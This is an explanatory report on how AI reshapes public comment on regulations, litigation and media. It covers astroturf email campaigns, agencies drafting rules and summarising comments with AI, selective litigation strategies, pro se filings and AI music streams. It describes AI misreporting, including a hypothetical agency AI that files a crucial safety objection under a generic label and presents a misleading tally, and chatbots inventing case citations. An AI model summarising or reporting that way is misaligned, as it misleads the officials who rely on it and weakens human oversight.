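A significant comment is roughly one that, if correct, would give the agency reason to change the rule. If ten thousand people write only that a rule costs too much, they have made one point. A plumber who explains that the required heater won't fit in most older flats has made another, and the agency has to answer both. So in principle, people influence a federal rule through reasons, not numbers. State and local agencies have their own procedures, and some leave the final decision to a board of politicians, who may care a great deal about how many people commented.

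### Twenty thousand emails about water heaters

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted on two rules, developed over nearly two years, that would have moved homes from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones. Manufacturers would have faced sales targets for electric models, starting at 30% in 2027 and rising to 90% in 2036, and would have paid fees on gas models. Residents could still have bought gas appliances. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

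The board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, although most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments. It rejected the rules 7 to 5. In February 2026 Hayley Smith of the Los Angeles Times reported that the emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertised itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reprints her investigation. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of SoCalGas, the region's gas utility, but he did not tell Smith who had paid for the campaign.

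The district's staff had noticed some odd emails. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the messages. Of the five who replied, two had sent an email and three knew nothing about it.

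Those three replies are good evidence that some emails were unauthorised, but they give little indication of how many. Even if the five people were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, because someone who learns that a stranger has used their name may be keener to reply than someone who clicked "send" months ago and forgot about it. The district drew no firm conclusion.

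CiviClick's founder, Chazz Clevinger, denies that this campaign used AI, though he confirmed to Takemura that the company sells AI tools for personalising messages. He says CiviClick contacted more than half a million people in the region. If so, about one in 25 responded, which seems possible if the company made responding easy. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, is highly sceptical of the denial. The public evidence doesn't establish whether the campaign used AI.

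It is also unclear whether the emails changed the vote. Agency insiders told Smith that the emails almost certainly influenced it. Evan George of UCLA, who watched the hearing, recalls in Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air* that many board members cited concerned citizens when explaining their votes. One said some constituents were ready to run him out of town. Klink claimed in a sponsored article that the platform had made the ultimate difference, but consultants have good reason to take credit for a win.

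Other pressures also pushed the board to reject the rules. SoCalGas and its allies had campaigned against them for months and encouraged mayors to testify. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that their coalition had already weakened and delayed the proposal. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents. A federal court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings in 2023, and shortly before the vote a US attorney warned the board that his office would challenge any penalty on gas appliances. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that members were worried about costs and the power grid. After rejecting the rules, the board agreed by 7 votes to 4 to consider weaker ones. The original rules would have passed if two of the seven members who voted against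 them had switched sides. The emails may have stopped two wavering members from switching, or they may have made no difference.

Someone paid for the email campaign and presumably wanted the result. If residents lost influence, they lost it to that client rather than to an AI system.

### Helping people comment and impersonating them

A company can lawfully look for people who dislike a proposal, offer each of them a draft letter and send it with their consent. Campaigners of all kinds have done this for decades. AI makes it cheaper and makes every letter different, so officials can no longer recognise a campaign by its identical wording. In Britain, a service called Objector scans planning applications, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches for residents with real objections. Two people from Kent founded it after spending hundreds of hours opposing an application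 near their home, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026).

Writing in someone's name without their consent is a different matter, whether a person or a machine does it. This happened at the Bay Area's air district, which was also considering limits on gas appliances. A watchdog group obtained 85 emails that board members had received through Speak4, another platform that advertises AI. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten carried the names of people who had not consented, according to the Sierra Club (2026). The emails were private, so the people named had little chance of finding out. Takemura notes that AI may or may not have written the forged emails.

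The Bay Area district's staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that the oil company gave about $150,000 to the business group that had paid for the emails. The donation is evidence that Chevron supports the group, but it probably didn't pay for those emails, because Chevron made it in the second quarter of 2026, after the Sierra Club had described them in March.

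California's legislature responded with SB 1159, which the governor signed in September 2026. The law bars anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency. It also specifies that AI systems are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on rulemaking, open meetings and public records. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person" (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026).

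The ban on impersonation applies only when AI is used. If Clevinger is right that his company used no AI, the ban would not have covered the South Coast emails even if all of them had been forged, although ordinary fraud laws might have. The limit on volume could also restrict one of the more hopeful uses of AI. Suppose a personal agent reads every proposed rule in the state and comments on the 300 that affect the person it works for. No ordinary person comments that often, so the law's protection might not extend to the agent, even though a large company can already pay lawyers to comment on 300 rules.

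A campaign that obtains real consent remains lawful, but it can still mislead a board. A firm might contact 500,000 residents and find 20,000 who agree to send an AI-written letter against a rule. Every letter is honest, but the board receives 20,000 objections because the firm's client paid to find objectors and no one did the same for supporters. If half of the objectors changed their minds, the firm could contact another 500,000 people and deliver the same number of letters. That number would then depend much more on the client's budget than on what residents want.

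### Reasons and numbers

AI-written comments are not yet common everywhere. The Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, ran Pangram, the detector that Decker used on congressional texts, on all 144 comments in two Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceedings, one on telephone networks and one on satellites. *AI Isn't Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, the institute's article on the results, which Claude wrote, reports that Pangram classed 131 comments as fully human and only two as fully AI-generated. The other eleven showed smaller signs of AI. In one company's filing, for example, the opening sections on its business and main concerns looked human, while AI seemed to have helped with the more routine proposals later on.

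A flood of comments was unlikely in these proceedings because most of the commenters were companies, trade associations and advocacy groups, which have lawyers and want the agency to take their arguments seriously. The institute notes that mass campaigns are more likely in disputes such as the one over net neutrality. In the FCC's 2017 proceeding on that issue, years before ChatGPT existed, nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake, the New York attorney general reported in 2021.

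The usual reassurance is that federal agencies weigh the substance of comments rather than count them, so an agency that receives 20,000 versions of one complaint can group them and reply once. That works well for form letters, but it helped less in Los Angeles, where the decision belonged to a board of elected and appointed members who thought they were hearing from constituents.

AI can also mass-produce substantive comments. Suppose a company's agents write 2,000 different technical objections to a rule, each with citations. Agency staff would have to check each one to know whether it is significant. At two hours each, this would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work. Even if every objection were weak, the company would gain a delay, which is valuable to anyone who profits from the current rule. An agency facing this workload has an obvious reason to have AI read the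 comments.

### AI that reads the comments

Agencies have used AI to categorise comments for years, but the newer tools make finer judgements. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Local bodies can also analyse feedback with an ordinary chatbot. *TUSD consultant used AI to parse school closure feedback* (Blaser, 2026) describes how a consultant to Tucson's school district used ChatGPT to summarise community feedback on proposed school closures. A board member was concerned about the use of ChatGPT, and the district's leaders defended it.

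Labeling a comment "support" or "oppose" leaves out the commenter's reasons, which are what the law requires an agency to consider. If the first thing officials see is that 80% of commenters oppose a rule, the count becomes part of a procedure that was supposed to be about reasons, and a paid campaign can inflate that count.

Summaries keep some of the commenters' reasons but may leave out the one that matters. Summaries written by human staff could do this too. A federal appeals court has warned that relying on "severely skewed staff summaries" may breach an agency's duty to consider comments, as Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out. AI summaries are also hard to check, because someone has to read the comments to find out what was left out, and the agency bought the tool to avoid reading them. Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, makes this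 point in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

Ascher suggests running the AI on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis. Staff could also pick out comments they consider significant and check whether the AI's summary includes them. Reading a random sample would be less useful, because if one comment in 10,000 contains the crucial point and staff read 500 at random, they have a 5% chance of seeing it.

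### Rules drafted in twenty minutes

In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and trains that carry toxic chemicals. Gregory Zerzan, its general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. He thought producing the draft with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. According to meeting notes, he said the department needed only a "good enough" rule, not even a very good one.

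Most of this was still a plan. The department had demonstrated Gemini to more than 100 employees, producing a document that looked like a proposed rule but seemed to be missing the regulatory text. One of those employees said the department had also used AI to draft a rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which it had not yet published. Two federal technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a government-wide effort, and one called it marketing.

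One attendee recalled the presenter saying that most of what goes into the preambles was "word salad", which Gemini could write. But the preamble is where the agency gives its reasons, and commenters who want to change a rule have to argue with those reasons. If AI wrote them after officials had made up their minds, a commenter could refute every one without addressing why the officials actually chose the rule.

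Other tools identify rules to repeal. In 2025 a leaked presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then a cost-cutting office in the Trump administration, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A DOGE associate created a tool called SweetREX for this purpose and pitched it to the housing department. Public Citizen says it is unclear whether anyone has used it. The Treasury has reported its own tool, which can identify rules for repeal and draft the documents.

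Some states have similar projects. Ohio officials credit an AI search tool with helping them remove about 2.2 million words from the state's administrative code. In July 2025 Virginia's governor at the time, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a pilot in which AI agents would search for rules that were redundant or contradicted a statute. The effects of these tools depend largely on what they search for. Few people would object to removing a rule about fax machines, but a tool that flags every rule a statute does not strictly require will also flag protections that people campaigned for and that an agency adopted at its own discretion.

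The United Arab Emirates, whose norms Besiroglu thought other countries might imitate, has announced a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to connect laws with court rulings and data on public services, and to suggest changes. At the launch, officials forecast that this would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. The country has no elected legislature that can block a law, so residents would have fewer chances than Americans to correct a bad draft.

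### Why reviewers defer to a machine's draft

The American plans all keep a person in charge of checking the AI's work, but how much protection this gives depends partly on how long that person has. DOGE proposed allowing 12 minutes for a person to review an AI-generated proposal to repeal a rule, according to Notice & Comment. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer could read about 3,000 words in that time, or roughly ten pages, with no time left to check citations.

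More time would help, but people also check less carefully when a machine has checked first, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed only about 59% of the events it failed to point out. Students without it noticed 97% of them, although both groups had the same gauges. Similarly, an official with an AI summary of 10,000 comments still has all the comments, but may not look for a point that the summary leaves out.

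People may not defer to machines more than to other people. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. The two findings are compatible, since people may relax whenever someone or something competent seems to have done the work. Neither study tested officials reviewing a long regulation drafted by a language model, so the size of the effect in that setting is unknown.

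Language models may make the problem worse because they write so fluently. At an event covered by Newhouse (2025), an expert worried that officials would trust an AI's answer because it sounded confident. Many people also work out what they think by writing, so an official who never drafts a rule may never notice that part of it doesn't make sense.

Ascher points out that senior officials have always signed work that their juniors drafted, so these risks are familiar. But junior staff can resist. A lawyer who thinks a rule is dangerous can argue, work slowly, resign or talk to a reporter, as several Department of Transportation employees did with ProPublica. Such resistance is a small example of implicit control, and a model that generally follows instructions provides much less of it. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including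 more than 100 attorneys.

### When AI answers AI

At a conference in January 2026, a technology official in the same department predicted that people would eventually just monitor "AI-to-AI interactions". Vendors already advertise most of the parts of such a system. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes agents that draft a proposed rule, a separate agent that checks the draft against legal requirements, and others that group the comments.

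Suppose a regulator asks an AI system to find rules that cost the railways money. The system suggests letting freight trains travel 2,000 miles between brake inspections instead of 1,000, and drafts the proposal. The railways' agents find 8,000 customers and employees willing to sign letters of support, and write a different letter for each person. A retired inspector, writing without help, explains that a common type of brake seal fails in very cold weather after about 1,200 miles. Another 250 people write that they are worried about accidents.

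The agency's AI reports that 97% of commenters support the change and files the inspector's letter under "general safety concerns". It drafts a reply saying that safety is the agency's highest priority. An official spends 12 minutes on the package and approves it. Nobody has forged anything, but the agency has arguably failed in its duty to answer the inspector. A court can correct this only if someone notices and sues.

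If people living near the tracks wanted the old rule back, a few hundred more letters would hardly change the summary. People could still change the result at other points in the process. The official who gave the AI its first instruction could have asked for rules that were costly and also did little for safety. That official answers to an elected president, so voters have some slow, indirect influence. A brake specialist on the staff would recognise the seal problem at once, if the agency still employed one and showed them the actual letter. White House reviewers could send the rule back. The inspector could also go to a journalist or a member of Congress, and Congress can overturn a new rule.

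Most of these opportunities belong to a few officials. The comment period is the one open to everybody, and it works only if a person or a competent AI pays attention to unusual letters. AI could do this well. An agency could tell its AI to ignore how many people support the rule and to list every factual claim that only one or two commenters make. The inspector's letter would then be near the top of the list, and she might have more influence than if tired staff had read the 8,251 letters.

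### Checking who is commenting

After the CiviClick emails, the South Coast district began to consider a secure portal for comments and a system to verify that a human sent each one. Even an automatic email asking each named sender to click a confirmation link might have helped, because people whose names someone else had used could have objected before the vote. Only five of the 172 people asked afterwards replied.

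Checks also discourage real commenters. California's open-meetings law lets people comment under an alias, and some, such as a tenant criticising a landlord, have good reason to. Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group that opposed SB 1159, argued that officials could not reliably separate real comments from fake ones without invading commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient commenter an AI and leave their comment out of the record. Planners interviewed for Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* suggest milder measures, such as asking only for a ZIP code, or confirming who people are and then letting them comment anonymously.

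Detecting AI-written text is a poor substitute for checking consent. SB 1159 lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide under another California law. But the Assembly committee described these tools as covering images, audio and video, and the South Coast emails were text. Even a perfect text detector would flag a disabled resident who asked a chatbot to help with a letter, and it would miss a forger who wrote without AI.

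An identity check also can't show a board whether the people who wrote in are typical. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, told Planning Magazine that the system had relied on comments taking some effort. That effort gave officials a rough idea of who cared, and AI can eliminate it. To find out how many residents oppose a rule, a board could poll 1,000 of them at random. The result would be accurate to about three percentage points however many emails arrived, and the board could then read the comments for their reasons. But a poll costs money, and most respondents will have given little thought to furnace emissions.

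People can also still attend public meetings. About 250 joined the South Coast meeting in person or online, and George, who watched for hours, thought they were all real people. But the meeting was on a Friday, when many of the 17 million people whose air the board regulates would have been at work.

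## Can cheap AI litigation change the law?

People who lose in a legislature or before an agency can still go to court, and the result can change the law for everyone else. Statutes leave many questions open. If a consumer law lets people cancel a contract by "written notice", a judge may have to decide whether an email counts. If the case reaches an appeals court, the court's answer normally becomes a precedent that binds the lower courts in its territory. Judges can only decide such questions when someone sues and the parties don't settle.

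### Settling the bad cases and fighting the good ones

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the legal scholar Marc Galanter distinguished one-shotters, such as a person hurt in a car crash, from repeat players, such as the insurance company. A repeat player is in court often enough to choose cases for the precedent they set. If it expects a case to produce a bad rule, it settles. If the facts are promising, it fights and appeals, even when settling would be cheaper. A one-shotter will probably never sue again, so has little reason to refuse a settlement for the sake of a better rule. Over time, precedents come to favour the repeat player, even if every judge is impartial.

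Galanter's example comes from a study of car manufacturers, whose dealers could sue them under a law requiring good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of its lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its conduct for years. It settled cases where the facts favoured the dealer. Most dealers cared more about money than precedent, so the courts mainly heard cases that suited the manufacturers.

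Galanter didn't think this was the main influence on the law. Judges have their own views and work within a legal tradition, and few lawsuits involve a disagreement about what the rule is. Later scholars disagreed about the evidence. *The Two Motifs of "Why the Haves Come Out Ahead"* cites a large body of research in which repeat players do better, but Lempert, in *A Classic at 25*, replied that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing itself mattered. Repeat players also tend to be richer, so they could be winning because they have better lawyers.

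Companies had software for choosing which cases to fight before they had chatbots. *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (Engstrom, 2023) describes tools that Walmart developed with a law firm and the company LegalMation for recurring disputes, such as slip-and-fall claims. The tools reportedly predict the outcome and cost of each case, partly from who the plaintiff's lawyer is. Walmart can then settle quickly with people who have strong claims and good lawyers, and fight the rest to judgment. Engstrom calls this the "litigation of losers". In federal civil cases that went to judgment, plaintiffs won 70% of the time in 1985 but have won 40% or less in recent decades. Selective settlement would lower plaintiffs' win rate, but Engstrom lists many other possible causes of the decline, including changes in the law and in the mix of cases.

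### A thousand disputes about gym fees

An example shows what changes when legal research and drafting become cheap. Suppose a gym chain has disputes with 1,000 former members. Each wants a refund of $3,000 in fees charged after they tried to cancel by email. No appeals court has ruled on whether an email counts as written notice. The average member would have a 60% chance of winning, so the chain expects to settle for about $1,800 each.

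The chain's AI reads every file and picks the 20 cases whose facts most favour the chain. These members sent vague messages to a trainer and then used the gym for months. The chain litigates all 20, because some will drop out and it needs at least one to reach an appeals court. If a member who wrote three clear emails sues in the meantime, the chain refunds the full $3,000 before a judge can rule. Eventually an appeals court holds that an email isn't notice unless the gym confirms it. The other 980 members now have a 20% chance of winning, and their claims settle for $600 instead of $1,800. All the prices in this example are invented.

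| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 1,000 files | $600,000 | $5,000 |
| Litigating 20 cases | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Saved on the other 980 | $1,176,000 | $1,176,000 |
| Net result | $224,000 loss | $971,000 gain |

Before AI, this strategy only made sense for companies that expected many more disputes of the same kind, as the car manufacturers did. With AI, it is worthwhile for the existing disputes alone, so many smaller companies could use it. The 980 members are worse off even though they never went to court. To change the rule, they would have to persuade a later court or the legislature, and the chain can afford to lobby against the change.

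The strategy could fail if favourable facts produce only a narrow precedent. If the court rules only on vague messages to trainers, the members who wrote clearly can argue that their cases are different. The strategy could also fail if members organise. A consumer group with the same AI could search for the best test case for the members' side, although it would need a member willing to refuse a full refund. A personal AI agent instructed only to get the money back would presumably accept the refund.

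Similar tools could help people who challenge governments. In *The 95% Problem*, Hughes describes using AI to compare possible claims against an agency with the complaints that other groups have already filed. The AI looks for strong claims that nobody else has made and that raise the same key question as a related case. This is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't show that the method wins cases.

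Litigation is also still far from free. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks in an October 2026 test of AI agents on legal work. (The three researchers work for micro1, which makes other tests of this kind.) The largest US law firms increased their revenue by 13% in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed, so the lawyers a company would want for an important appeal are getting more expensive.

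### More people are suing without a lawyer

So far, the best-documented change involves one-shotters. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. From fiscal year 2005 to 2022, about 23,000 new cases a year involved someone without a lawyer. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025, and the share of all cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. The count for 2026 had reached 29,323 by May, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs.

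Shah and Levy also ran the AI-text detector Pangram on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints written by lawyers, so these figures don't measure how many people without lawyers used AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests other causes. One is that households have more debt, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford lawyers. Another is that federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of the public have pulled back under the Trump administration. The first explanation fits poorly, because the number of defendants without lawyers fell slightly while the number of plaintiffs nearly doubled. The second could explain part of the jump in 2025, but the share had already reached 14.5% in the year ending September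 2024, before the administration took office.

Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group because they generally have little access to chatbots. By 2025, the share of cases without a lawyer had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners than among prisoners in the same districts, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison is imperfect because about nine in ten prisoner cases already involved someone without a lawyer, which left little room for an increase, and because a retreat by federal agencies might affect the two groups differently.

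In civil rights suits, where plaintiffs usually have to write a full complaint, the share of plaintiffs without lawyers rose from 26% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in filings in California's small-claims courts, which don't allow lawyers to appear and use a one-page form. Economic hardship would probably have increased small claims too, so AI seems likely to explain much of the rise, though nobody has measured exactly how much.

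Few of these plaintiffs win. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* reports that plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017. Shah and Levy found that they still win less than 1% of the cases that end within 180 days. But about a fifth of such cases settle, and because there are now more of them, the number of settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the plaintiffs who settled may have received money they would never have sought without AI.

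*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used features such as vocabulary and unusually even sentence lengths to identify complaints that looked AI-written. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the AI-like ones had more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Cohen-Sasson found no significant difference in how often plaintiffs won. These figures cover only finished cases, and stronger recent ones may still be open. People with weak claims may also be more likely to paste in a chatbot's text unedited, in which case the AI didn't cause the dismissals.

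Weak lawsuits can affect the law. When a court dismisses one, the next defendant may be able to cite its reasoning, and an appeal can turn that reasoning into binding precedent. If AI encourages thousands of people to bring weak claims on a new question, companies may get favourable rulings without having to select the cases themselves. None of these studies tested whether this has happened.

### Fake citations and lawful pressure

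When Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury, his lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and in 2023 the judge fined them (Roberts, 2025, *Will AI hold up in court?*). Courts can also punish people who represent themselves for citing invented cases. Such citations are fairly easy to catch because the other side can look them up and find nothing, and better models and automatic checks should make them rarer.

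A large number of competent filings is much harder to punish. Suppose a landlord answers a tenant's lawsuit with ten motions, each well argued and supported by real cases. The tenant has to respond to all ten. Federal rules forbid filings meant to harass or to run up costs needlessly, but each motion has a respectable purpose on its face, so a judge would have to infer the improper one.

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to encourage this kind of contest. If both sides produce twice as many good arguments, neither may be any closer to winning, and the side with higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. They compare AI with the arrival of digital documents. Before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. Digital documents were easier to search, but lawyers had far more of them to demand and more irrelevant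 material in which to bury what mattered. A trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties handed over more than 1,000 pages for every page used at trial.

AI should also help protect people against AI-written court filings. The tenant's chatbot could summarise the ten motions and draft replies in an afternoon. But the tenant still has to decide which replies are right without a lawyer to ask, and a mistake would hurt the tenant more than the landlord.

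Judges have to deal with everything both sides file. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each filing, order and hearing. By mid-2025, a case involving someone without a lawyer generated 23.3 entries in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. There were also more of these cases, so the average court's total entries from them rose 158%. In cases where both sides had lawyers, entries per case rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers are adding to the workload too. Judges have complained about the number, length and complexity of AI-written filings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wake Up Call* (2026).

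Cases took about as long to finish as before the pandemic, so the courts had not visibly slowed down. But they have limited room to expand, because only Congress can add permanent federal judgeships. If filings keep growing, Curl and colleagues expect judges either to delegate more to their assistants or to take longer, which would help whichever side can more easily wait.

### Judges who consult a chatbot

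Judges with too much to read have a reason to use AI, and some already do. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" and discussed its answers in a published opinion. In October 2025 two federal trial judges acknowledged that staff members had used AI to draft orders that contained serious errors.

Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties agree to use instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association has introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that are argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews its draft decisions. Arbitration decisions set no binding precedent, so a bad one does limited damage to the law. For the same reason, a company that wants to keep a question away from the courts, such as the gym chain, could put an arbitration clause in its contracts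 to avoid the risk of an unfavourable precedent.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, tested how an AI's legal judgment differs from a human's. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that 31 US federal judges had already taken, a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The versions varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. The human judges gave some weight to sympathy. Posner found the same contrast in further experiments, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. The judges' behaviour could be a weakness, or it could be wise, since a rule that produces a cruel result may be a bad rule.

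If judges came to rely on an AI that follows precedent this strictly, litigants would gain more from choosing which cases set precedents. A human judge might find a way around the gym ruling for a woman who sent a vague email from her mother's hospital room, but an AI that behaved like GPT-4o would probably apply it. The chain could also run all 1,000 files through the same model in advance to see which cases the chain would win.

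Reliance on AI could also change who interprets the law. Hundreds of federal judges now read statutes in different ways, and their disagreements give higher courts several readings to choose from. If most of them started from the same two or three models, they would disagree less. A developer's decision about how its model should read an unclear word could then influence cases across the country, even if the developer had no stake in them. No one has shown that this happens, and judges can reject a model's reading just as they reject lawyers' arguments.

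### Do the old limits still work?

Cheaper litigation would help many people who are now shut out. In US debt-collection suits, more than 70% of defendants lose because they never respond, according to Curl and colleagues, though many of the suits have no merit. New York offers a tick-box form, but defendants must decide whether to invoke "laches", the defence that the other side waited unreasonably long to sue. A chatbot could explain the term in a sentence. But most states allow only lawyers to give legal advice on a particular case, which may discourage organisations from offering such a chatbot and does little to restrain a debt collector that has its own lawyers. Upsolve, a non-profit that trained volunteers to help with the form, won a court order protecting its work but lost it on appeal.

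*Law's Cost Disease* (Abramowicz, 2025) argues that if AI made legal work much cheaper, more people could enforce their rights, defendants with good cases would be less willing to pay to settle, and more cases would go to trial. This would weaken repeat players' advantage, because judges would see more ordinary cases alongside the ones repeat players choose to litigate. But cheaper litigation can also change what a law does without a vote. Abramowicz points out that criminal penalties are harsh partly to encourage plea bargains. If trials became cheap for prosecutors, they could insist on longer sentences than legislators intended.

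Some formal limits on lawsuits remain. To have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must have suffered a real injury, so a company or an AI agent can't sue over anything it likes. (Whether an AI could sue in its own name is a separate question.) But the gym chain has a genuine dispute with all 1,000 members, and a campaign that wants to challenge a law can use AI to search for someone with the right injury and offer to pay for the case.

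Filing a federal civil suit costs $405. That used to be small next to a lawyer's bill, but it may now be the largest expense for someone who drafts a complaint with a chatbot. The fee hasn't stopped the increase in filings, and the new plaintiffs aren't mainly people who get it waived. Cohen-Sasson found that among plaintiffs without lawyers, the share who received a waiver fell from 42% to 36%. A much higher fee would deter more people, but it would hardly matter to a company that files 20 carefully chosen cases.

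Courts can also order vexatious litigants, people who repeatedly bring baseless suits, to get permission before filing again. These orders don't cover anyone who repeatedly brings sound cases, and they work much less well against 50 people who file one suit each than against one person who files 50. Among the complaints that Cohen-Sasson studied, 79% of the AI-like ones came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70% of the others.

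The cost of going to court used to discourage many of the weak claims that these limits now have to control. But it also kept out people with strong claims and little money, so few would want to restore it in full. Sherman reports in *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* that members of the Judicial AI Consortium, a group that includes federal judges, want courts to adapt their case management rather than restrict access. Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the main federal judges, or even creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. This could give people much faster answers. But an unusual claim can look weak at first, and if the AI filtered it out, no human judge would get the chance to change the law in response.

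## What happens to human creators when machines make most media?

Unlike law, culture has no procedure for deciding what becomes part of it. A song, a joke or a way of cooking enters a culture when enough people take it up. People influence culture by making things, choosing among them and paying for the ones they like. AI can now produce songs, articles, pictures and videos for almost nothing, so it could easily outproduce people, but that alone wouldn't mean people had lost influence.

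Suppose a small streaming service carries 100 songs, and AI made 60 of them. AI's share of production is 60%. If listeners spend 2% of their time on those songs, AI's share of attention is 2%. If the service doesn't pay for AI songs, AI's share of income is zero. AI's share of creative decisions matters most for human influence, but it is the hardest to measure. It could be well above 60% if the singers of the other 40 songs took their lyrics and melodies from a chatbot. It could be much lower if a person wrote the words to every AI song and rejected fifty versions of each.

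### Half the uploads, almost none of the listening

Some of the best figures come from music, because streaming services receive most new songs and can count the plays. The French service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, gave similar figures in an April interview covered by AppleInsider. Tidal, a smaller service, published its own figures in November, according to *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* (Giella, 2026).

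| | AI's share of new tracks | What listeners play |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | More than 50% on peak days | AI tracks get 1–3% of streams |
| Apple Music | More than a third | AI tracks get less than 0.5% of listening |
| Tidal | 43% over 90 days | 96% of AI tracks have no plays at all |

Even Deezer's 1–3% probably overstates how much people listen to AI music. The company found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, which usually means bots played the songs to collect royalties. If that rate still holds, genuine listening could be as low as 0.15–0.45% of all streams, close to Apple's figure. Tidal's figure is less striking than it looks, because many human songs go unheard too. The data firm Luminate found that about a quarter of all tracks on streaming services had no plays in 2023.

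We can't conclude from these numbers that listeners gave AI music a fair hearing and rejected it, because any song left off playlists would get few plays, whether a person or a machine made it. Deezer keeps every AI track it detects out of its recommendations and playlists. Spotify has pulled more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks from its recommendations, according to *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations* (Houghton, 2026).

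Listeners are also bad at recognising AI music. In a 2025 survey that the polling firm Ipsos ran for Deezer, 97% of people failed a blind test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant getting all three right, someone tossing a coin for each song would have failed only 87.5% of the time, so the AI songs may have misled people. In the 2026 edition, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. But *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track. AI music could still be a small share of their collections. If everyone had 500 songs, 57% of people would have at least one AI song even if AI had made only about one song in 600.

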